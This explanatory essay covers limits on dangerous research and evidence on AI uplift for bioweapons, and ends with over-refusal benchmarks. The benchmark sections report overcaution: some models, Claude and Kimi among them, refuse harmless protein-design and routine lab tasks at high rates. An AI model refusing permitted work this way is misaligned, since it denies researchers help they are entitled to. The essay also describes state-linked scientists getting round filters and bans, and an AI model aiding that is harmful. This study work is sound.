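In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The next month flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for sixty days. The pause lasted a year, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

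The limit on publication ended sooner. The board had wanted health officials and qualified scientists to receive the full details privately, but no system existed for choosing them, and export laws made selective sharing difficult. Supporters of publication also argued that countries with infected birds needed the details to watch for dangerous changes in the virus. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the researchers had revised the papers, and both were published by the end of June.

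The dispute then moved from publishing to funding. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused its funding for some *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. It lifted the pause in 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case. New rules in May 2024 required special review for more studies, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). A year later President Trump ordered another halt. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts found the order so vague that it might stop useful, low-risk studies.

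The current policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this by seven outcomes, which include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban applies only if the work could also have serious consequences for society. Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still get federal money if an independent board confirms that it falls outside the ban. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants and its eligibility for new ones for up to five years.

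Earlier American policies relied more on lists of pathogens. The new policy covers any biological agent and asks researchers to judge the risks themselves, including information hazards. This avoids one of the problems that Marchant and Pope describe, since a list can't include a pathogen that nobody has made yet. But researchers find it harder to tell what is allowed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out too permissive or too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The timetable is also confusing, because one section gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180.

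The effects of the 2025 order, which aimed to prevent pandemics, support the critics. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says that officials suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that suspended work would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements, which were due on 17 November on the shorter timetable. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still listed the work as paused in mid-November, by which time the tuberculosis research had been held up for more than a year.

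The American Society for Microbiology says that closing such broad categories of research will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, who would rather pay for safer facilities and better training. The ban also has a large gap, because private laboratories that take no federal money can still do the forbidden work. The US government says it would need new legislation to stop them.

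### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their DNA from only one form, and their proteins almost entirely from one form. *Mirror bacteria* would be cells made from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against doing so. Such cells might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally kill bacteria, and so spread almost unchecked. Several scientists who had tried to make mirror bacteria now oppose making them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

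The warning went further than Asilomar. It advised against making mirror bacteria even as an experiment, however secure the laboratory, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from the same month. A statement from a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary left more room for new evidence, saying that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", as quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder simply added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

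In 2026 the restraint was holding. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. The US policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Huxiu says that no government has yet passed a law against the research.

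Two years of restraint are weak evidence that the restraint works, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in that time anyway. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) says that it might become possible in ten to thirty years. Scientists have also given up very little so far, because useful work is easier to separate from dangerous work here than it was in nuclear physics. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works with mirror proteins, points out that mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, whereas mirror bacteria would be dangerous and not very useful.

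The disagreement is about the steps in between. Some scientists would like to build a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it could help manufacture mirror molecules for medicine. Others think building one would bring scientists too close to making mirror bacteria. Oehm wants the limit set well before the final step, because a limit just short of disaster leaves no room for mistakes. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the danger. He says some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals and several common antibiotics should still work against mirror bacteria. If he is right, an early limit would block useful research and add very little safety.

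### Does forbidding science usually fail?

| | What people restricted | Who agreed | How long it held | What it cost | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Publishing results | Most physicists in 1939, journal editors in 1940 | Weeks in 1939, five years from 1940 | Delayed papers and a clue for Soviet physicists | Paris published in 1939; the US released an account in 1945 |
| *The Progressive* | Publishing one article | A judge, at the government's request | Six months | Legal fees, a limit on the press and wide publicity | A newspaper printed similar information |
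| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments | Nearly all biologists in the field | Seven months, then years of precautions | Slower research | Scientists agreed on precautions |
| Bird flu | Details of two papers, then experiments and funding | An advisory board, flu researchers and later the US government | Months for the papers, a year for the experiments, repeated halts in funding | Delays to work on flu and other diseases | The board changed its advice; funding limits continue |
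| Mirror bacteria | Making the cells | Many leading scientists and some funders | Since December 2024 | Little so far | It continues |

Marchant and Pope's argument holds up well as a claim about permanent prevention, since none of the four older efforts kept knowledge secret for good. But Szilard wanted to keep Germany from getting a bomb first, and Berg wanted time to think. Both got at least part of what they wanted, so a restriction that fails to prevent a discovery can still succeed if people needed only a delay.

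The record gives less support to their preference for voluntary methods. Asilomar is their best example, but Szilard's voluntary plan of 1939 collapsed when one laboratory refused, and the attempt to limit publication of the bird-flu papers lasted only months. Laws against human cloning, which they criticise for bad drafting, have worked better than one might expect. Nearly thirty years after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned baby. The laws aren't the only reason, since cloning is difficult and few people want it. In 2018, however, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, defying a norm that nearly all his colleagues accepted. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, which may deter others more than a code of conduct would.

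No one can work out a reliable success rate from such cases, because failed bans become famous, while experiments that microbiologists decide not to do, like those Kempner's respondents mentioned, are almost never recorded.

### Buying time

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with it. Biologists used theirs to design precautions before and during the Asilomar meeting. Flu researchers stopped for a year without settling which experiments were worth the risk, so people have had the same argument over every new policy. The time before anyone can make a mirror bacterium could be more productive. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants to scientists who study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work, without making anything close to a living mirror cell.

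How long restraint can last depends heavily on how many people are able to do the work. As with the unilateralist's curse, a single laboratory can break an agreement. If each laboratory has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, the chance that all of them keep the agreement for ten years is 82 per cent for 20 laboratories, 14 per cent for 200 and practically zero for 2,000. Inspections and penalties can reduce each laboratory's chance of breaking the agreement, but they become harder to apply as the number of laboratories grows.

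Restraint is also easier early on, because few people have built a career or a company on the work. But people know little about the danger at that stage, and by the time they understand a technology's effects, it is hard to change. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Biologists in 1974 overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA, and people who restrict mirror biology now may be making the same mistake. They can limit how much useful research such a mistake would block by restricting only the last steps and saying in advance what evidence would change their minds, as the 2025 statement does.

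### Restraint when AI supplies the skill

Szilard could write to most of the scientists able to do the work, and Berg could reach those in his field through a letter in a journal. Both relied on very few others having the necessary skill. The UN's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that progress in mirror biology could let a wider range of people try to create a mirror organism. AI could have the same effect in many fields. *Biological risk from the mirror world* judged mirror life to be decades away, but left any acceleration from AI out of that estimate.

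AI probably weakens voluntary restraint more than it weakens law. Marchant and Pope trust professional codes because scientists who break them damage their reputation wherever they work, whereas scientists can escape a national ban by moving abroad. But a code can't deter someone outside the profession who has learned the techniques from an AI system, because that person has no scientific reputation to lose. A law against dangerous work applies to that person as much as to a professor, though it can be enforced only if someone notices the work.

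Restricted research may become harder to notice. A biology laboratory needs equipment, supplies and usually a building with other people in it, but someone can design an organism on a rented computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* mentions that AI systems have already designed bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The American ban of July 2026 does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person the government considers a security concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government decided to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. The government has a good reason for this, since a design infects nobody until someone builds it, and similar designs may lead to medicines. But preventing harm then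 depends mostly on controlling whether designs are turned into living organisms.

Those controls resemble the ones on plutonium and enriched uranium. NIH guidance of November 2026, summarised by Harvard Medical School, requires researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting in July 2027. A similar rule takes effect that October for machines that make DNA in a user's own laboratory. BBC Science Focus reports that experts are considering legal limits on long pieces of mirror DNA. Such controls can work even when thousands of people know what to do, as long as few companies sell what they need. However, the NIH rule binds only its grantees, so a buyer with private money could still look for a careless supplier. Restraint is harder still in mathematics and computer science, where people can use an idea without needing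 any physical material. American officials and academic cryptographers were already arguing about this in the 1970s.

Only a few companies train the most capable AI systems, and they can withhold help much as a few journal editors could keep uranium research out of print in 1940. Nobody outside Breit's committee was giving away the uranium research, but the makers of open-weight models may one day give away the help these companies withhold. Until then, withholding it can give defenders time to screen DNA orders and develop treatments.

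## How much does AI help people misuse biology and chemistry?

Refusing to answer a question protects people only if the answer would have made an attacker more likely to succeed. The evidence on whether AI systems give such help comes from written tests, laboratory trials, forecasts, and companies' records of user requests. Most of it concerns biology, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that researchers have paid less attention to chemical weapons.

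### Written tests

The best-known test in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025) gave virologists questions from their own specialities and let them search the internet. The virologists scored about 22 per cent on average. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models at the time, scored about 44 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the virologists.

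By early 2026, according to the International AI Safety Report, AI systems matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Experts still led on some, such as a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, on which they scored 54 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44.

A low score on such a test is reassuring, because a system that can't answer questions about virology probably can't coach a beginner through an experiment. A high score is harder to interpret. Whoever wrote the question has already noticed the problem, described it in technical language and left out irrelevant details. A beginner might not be able to do this. The format also matters a great deal. *LABBench2* (2026), a revised set of biology research tasks, requires open answers and often requires the system to find the right paper or file. Models were between 26 and 46 per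 cent less accurate on it than on the earlier version.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to everyday laboratory work. The researchers collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments, and asked nine models to work out suitable changes themselves. Claude Opus 5 earned 59 per cent of the available marks, and the others between 34 and 47 per cent. An answer could earn most of the marks and still contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment.

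Other tests measure people working with AI. On eight sets of written biology questions, novices with AI systems were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had taken, though the AI systems did even better on their own. AI also helped experts in tests that Anthropic reported in 2026, in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a biological catastrophe. Those with AI earned 64 per cent of the marks, compared with 37 per cent for those with only the internet. The assessors did not consider even the best plan fully workable.

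### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that, unlike these, required hands-on laboratory work. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biology or a related science.

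The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI systems as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or gave them a procedure to follow.

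The five tasks used harmless materials and resembled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

That difference means very little, because two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that many more people would finish, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

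Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent of people grew cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably concludes that a large effect was unlikely.

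Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users. The systems could examine pictures, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded one of their work.

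Participants' work in the trial was in some ways easier than an attacker's, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. But it was also harder in that they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is hard to put into words. On this view, a written answer can't replace months of laboratory practice, so AI will not help beginners much however capable it becomes.

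*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested this explanation. A team from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute, reviewed the participants' conversations with AI systems and their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the task of assembling DNA. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which they could do at a computer.

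In the AI group, 60 people requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which made a lack of hands-on skill seem like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose attempt could have worked, of whom 12 (41 per cent) succeeded.

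If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, wrong advice was clearly a large part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also did much worse on badly written questions, which beginners are likely to ask.

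The reanalysis weakens the argument from tacit knowledge but doesn't refute it, because more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, divides tacit knowledge by how long it takes to learn. People can learn to handle liquids and keep samples clean within days or weeks, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. The paper argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial supports the claim that people can learn basic skills quickly, since more than half of the novices learned to grow cells without AI. It gives less support to the claim that those skills are enough for misuse, because hardly anyone in either group completed all three core tasks.

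Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. A single success shows that such work is possible, but not how many people try it and fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed.

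### Why one trial can't settle it

AI companies release new models much faster than anyone can run a laboratory trial. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published the reflections of a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial. A team of four needed more than a year to organise the trial, and four leading models came out while it was under way. The researcher recommends running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether scores on written tests predict what people can do.

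The reanalysis gives good reason to think that novices were held back by the older models' mistakes as well as by their own lack of hands-on skill. Newer models give better advice, so a null result for the old ones is weaker evidence about them. But nobody has published a similar trial with the models of late 2026, so we don't know how much better novices would do today.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which came out before the Active Site results, also found mixed evidence. Most earlier uplift studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date. A more recent study tested harmless stand-ins for the steps in acquiring a biological weapon and found that AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help compared with the internet alone. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices, although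 none had firm evidence of this. Equipment and regulated materials remained hard to obtain, however much information the models provided.

### From a list of molecules to a weapon

The gap between a computer's output and a weapon is easiest to see in chemistry. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who worked on drug discovery, reported that they had taken a model that normally helped them avoid toxic compounds and made it search for them instead. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known chemical weapons and others that nobody had described. They did this for a conference on how new science might affect weapons treaties, and they did not make any of the molecules.

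The number 40,000 still appears in warnings about AI. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in Japanese, uses it in the headline but also reports that many scientists think existing precautions are enough.

The list was a set of predictions. Some of the molecules would have been less poisonous than the model estimated, and others would have been impossible to make or would have fallen apart. A person who wanted to use one would have needed controlled ingredients, equipment and enough skill to survive the work, and would then have had to make a useful quantity and get it to the victims. Chemists have also known how to make nerve agents since the 1930s, so thousands of new candidates are of little use to someone who can't make the known ones. A government with a staff of chemists might gain more. The demonstration was good evidence that people can also use a tool for making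 medicines to look for poisons, but it did not measure uplift, since nobody tried to use the results.

### Five groups of users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gave the public its first detailed look at real users. It describes five cases in which scientists who hid their locations, and in some cases the purpose of their work, used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and said it was not asserting that any of the scientists intended harm.

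| Subject of the research | Peaceful use | Possible misuse | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How chikungunya virus spreads and avoids immunity | Vaccines and treatments | A more harmful virus | A filter blocked requests for help with a grant proposal, but Claude later helped edit the group's research papers |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Warning of a pandemic strain | A strain that spreads between people | Older, weaker models helped with planning and data analysis |
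| How viruses related to smallpox avoid immunity | Safer, weakened viruses | Viruses that are harder to fight | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant proposal in about an hour |
| Molecules from animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Claude helped build a catalogue and software for improving the molecules |
| Redesigned toxins | Medicines | New poisons | Claude helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

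Anthropic learned of the chikungunya proposal in May 2026. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain, and the applicants wanted to find changes that would make it more harmful. Such work can help vaccine designers. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the research at a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities, but the people who had supplied the access returned within days. They could also turn to another company's model, and, as Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report*, nobody outside knows whether that model answered.

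Some of the coverage made the cases sound more conclusive than they were. The title of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* goes well beyond what Anthropic asserted. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described about 35 research efforts, found in a search of 30 days of activity, as potentially concerning. Anthropic had said that most of them were ordinary civilian science. It also did not block all five projects at the time. In the last three cases, its filter let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were trained scientists studying new questions.

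The cases show that scientists with state support want this help enough to get round restrictions, and that they use it for real research. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to tell from these cases how much difference the help made. The scientists might have written much the same proposals without Claude, only more slowly. The company itself judged that the help in the bird-flu case was mainly clerical. It also chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such use is. Outsiders have reason to check the company's account, because it concludes that the company should offer its best biology tools only to trusted users, but they can't check it without the names.

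The cases also involve a different group of people from the Active Site trial. Even if AI gave novices no help, it might save an expert team months of work.

### When the same request fits a vaccine and a weapon

These requests can't be sorted by subject under international law, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same experiment can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. Sometimes even the scientists don't know the purpose. Thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work, so they would have sincerely given a misleading answer if asked what they were doing.

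Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the published details whether any of the five projects belonged to a weapons programme. The pathogens were already making people ill in parts of the world, and armed forces, including America's, study infectious diseases to protect their troops. To judge this, he would want to know what the scientists had published, who paid them and whether their country had an active weapons programme. An AI company rarely learns any of this from a conversation.

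Hiding a location is some evidence that a user works for a weapons programme, but how much depends on who else has a reason to hide. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who make a certain request work for a weapons programme, and that they hide their location ten times as often as honest scientists. A user who hides their location then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for a weapons programme. But the company doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so everybody who uses it there has to hide their location. In those countries, hiding doesn't distinguish weapons workers from honest scientists, and the chance stays at 1 in 10,000. Another expert told Gounder that the cases were compatible with ordinary scientists trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

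Hiding the subject of the research is a stronger sign. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague. An honest scientist has less reason to do that, though they might fear rivals or have to follow a government's secrecy rules.

A fair decision-maker should therefore require stronger evidence for responses that would do more harm to an innocent person. Declining one request only delays a scientist, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of bad intent can justify it if the answer could help cause a pandemic. Closing an account requires better evidence, and reporting a named scientist to a government requires much better evidence still, because it could end a career or put someone in danger. The location rule made some bans easier for the company to justify, because the company could prove that a user had broken the rule without proving anything about weapons. But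 such a ban should not be used publicly as evidence that the user was building a weapon.

The decision-maker should also divide the request where possible. In the chikungunya case, an AI system could explain the disease, summarise published work on vaccines and help plan a trial of a treatment, while declining to help design a more harmful virus. This would withhold the help that mattered most to someone who wanted a weapon, while scientists would lose help with one part of their work. If the scientists could show that an independent safety board had approved the project, the company would have a reason to reconsider its refusal.

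Dividing the request would not work for the venom research, because a search for molecules that act on nerves can turn up both painkillers and paralysing agents. The size of the worst case matters more here. A toxin doesn't spread from person to person, so misuse would probably kill far fewer people than a new pandemic virus, and refusing would delay medicines that many patients need. That favours helping scientists whose identity and institution the company can check. The same standards should apply to scientists of every nationality, but a company may be unable to check credentials in a country where it doesn't operate. Honest scientists there would then be refused help through no fault of their own.

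### How far the numbers go

The expected-value test needs an estimate of how much an AI system's answers add to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The Active Site trial measured only how much 2025 models changed novices' chances of success on separate, harmless tasks.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, biology experts and people with good records at prediction estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if an upcoming trial found a fivefold uplift. This is the most direct link anyone has offered between a trial result and a real outbreak, but it rests on judgement. The forecasters had also wrongly expected AI to raise the share of people who completed the trial's core tasks from 12 to 27 per cent.

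Surveys are even weaker evidence. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 per cent of whom thought that AI was already meaningfully raising the risk of a biological weapon or would do so within two or three years. A company can learn from this what well-informed people fear, but not how much AI increases the risk.

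The effect of doubling a risk depends on how large it was to begin with, so even a reliable forecast of a doubling would leave out the most important number. In the earlier example of help that would save 300 lives a year, the break-even point was an added risk of 3 in 100,000. Doubling the risk would add more than thirty times that amount if the risk without AI were 1 in 1,000, but only about a thirtieth of it if the risk were 1 in a million. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, and one kind of answer from one company would account for only part of any increase.

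The missing number matters less for requests that honest people almost never need to make. If refusing led to only one death a year, the break-even point would fall to 1 in 10 million, and doubling even the smaller of those two risks would add ten times that much risk. Very rough estimates are therefore enough to justify refusing to give working instructions for a pandemic weapon. For ordinary virology, where refusing could lead to many deaths, the present evidence can't show that refusing is worthwhile.

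Better estimates would be cheap compared with what is at stake. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and adding another model to such a trial is fairly easy once researchers have recruited participants. Trials of trained biologists would be harder to run, because researchers would have to find willing experts and decide what counts as success in new research. No such laboratory trial appears to have been published, even though all the users in the September cases were working scientists.

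## What do refusals cost honest researchers, and are there better limits?

The expected-value test also requires an estimate of what honest people lose when an AI system refuses to help them. Part of that loss comes from *over-refusal*, or refusing requests that carry no serious risk. It is easier to measure than uplift because researchers can send the same harmless requests to many systems and count the refusals. Several teams did this for biology in 2026.

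### The same task with different targets

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 AI models 141 requests for help with designing proteins, repeating each one five times. The requests came in groups of three that set the same task for different targets. In one group, the task was to design a protein that sticks tightly to a harmless human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium or a strictly controlled bacterial toxin. Because the task stays the same, any difference in refusals within a group should come from the target.

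In May 2026 the models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 per cent for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On the harmless human proteins alone, Kimi refused 92 per cent of requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 58 per cent. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and the remaining 13 models refused 6 per cent or less.

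Even a low refusal rate can be a nuisance when an AI system runs a long chain of programs, because one refusal can stop the whole chain. If each of ten steps has a 5 per cent chance of refusal, the task has a 40 per cent chance of stopping before the end.

Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for all the others they tested, with a plausible range from 6 to 78. They found no clear difference in refusals between American and Asian models, but they compared so few models that they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Nearly all of the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy in general terms, which suggests that a filter applied a fixed rule and the model did not weigh each request.

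Some of the refusals on the riskiest targets may also have been mistakes, since a protein that sticks to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Fifteen extra requests that openly aimed to make something more harmful provided a clearer test. Seven models, including all four from Anthropic, refused these every time, while Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused all 75 but only 3 per cent of the requests about human proteins. So a company can build a model that refuses openly harmful requests without refusing much harmless work.

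The refusal rate for requests about human proteins rose from 33 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 77 per cent with 4.7. The older model already refused every request about the riskiest targets, so on this test the change hindered research without adding protection. A stricter filter may be harder to trick, but the test used direct requests, so it didn't measure that.

### Questions near the boundary

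*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of questions. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts in three sets. The 249 prompts in the highest-risk set ask for help with tasks such as obtaining dangerous pathogens, and Marshall and colleagues think AI systems should refuse them for nearly everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. The last 144 are harmless questions that a system should always answer, and many are about subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as virology and laboratory safety.

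The table compares refusal rates on both tests. The last column combines the two sets that a system should refuse for the general public.

| Model | Protein design, harmless targets | Protein design, riskiest targets | BioTIER, harmless questions | BioTIER, risky questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 21% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 100% | 24% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | About 2% or less | 67% |
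| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 2–5% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | About 2% or less | 46% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 95% | About 2% or less | Under 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Under 1% | 1% | About 2% or less | About 10% |

Kimi looks like the strictest model on one test and a permissive one on the other, so a single refusal rate is a poor guide to how a model will treat a particular scientist. Small changes in wording also matter. When Weidener and colleagues changed the short instruction before each request, refusal rates moved by 27 to 87 percentage points for three models from other companies, but by at most 7 for Anthropic's.

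Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions. Wrong refusals came mainly from the strictest Claude models and clustered in subjects near the boundary of real danger. Marshall and colleagues conclude that defining this boundary more clearly would prevent many of them. A clearer definition may help with general questions, but it doesn't explain why some models refused to help with ordinary human proteins. Scientists who engineer proteins may meet refusals every day, even if students who ask how vaccines work rarely do.

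BioTIER also leaves out some of the harm refusals do to professionals. The test treats the user as a member of the public, so it counts a refusal of any of the 149 dual-use questions as correct, even though that refusal would hinder a virologist who needed the answer.

The strictest models also refused the wrong questions. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, although an explanation usually helps an attacker much less than a procedure does. Yet in one high-risk subject, which the paper does not name, the four models with the best safety scores answered most of the questions they should have refused.

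### Filters that react to words

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which can open files and run programs, on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard in the attached data. One routine task is a request for proteins that would stick to a cobra toxin, a step towards an antivenom. One hazardous task is a request for help producing an unnamed protein that can be identified as a toxin only by examining the attached file.

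Refusal rates across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it ranged from 7 to 74 per cent for routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent for hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from a separate filter that blocked the request before the model could examine the biology. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of routine tasks, and the model refused another 4 per cent.

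The comparison exaggerates how badly the filters would do on ordinary requests. The routine tasks were full of words like "pathogen", while Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous ones to avoid such words. But a careful attacker would avoid them too. Wintermute and colleagues say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so refusing one isn't always a mistake. Refusing one is still stricter than the journals were when they published the original work.

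LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* was led by people who work for companies that use AI in biology, so they had a stake in the result. In it, one of them, Patrick Boyle, describes his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". Outsiders can check only two of the 107 tasks, because the team keeps the rest private for safety.

Models might refuse more hazardous tasks if they first consider whether a task is safe. When Wintermute and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge a task's safety, the models correctly refused between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13 per cent when they were only asked to do the work. That is a small improvement from a low base, and the filters blocked so many requests that few cases were left to judge.

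### A question about soap

In September 2026 the researcher Bede Constantinides and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked several models a real question about a way of diagnosing infections by reading all the DNA in a patient's sample. Most of that DNA comes from the patient, so laboratories can break open the human cells with saponin, a soap-like substance from plants, and then destroy the DNA inside. Quick asked how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in very salty water.

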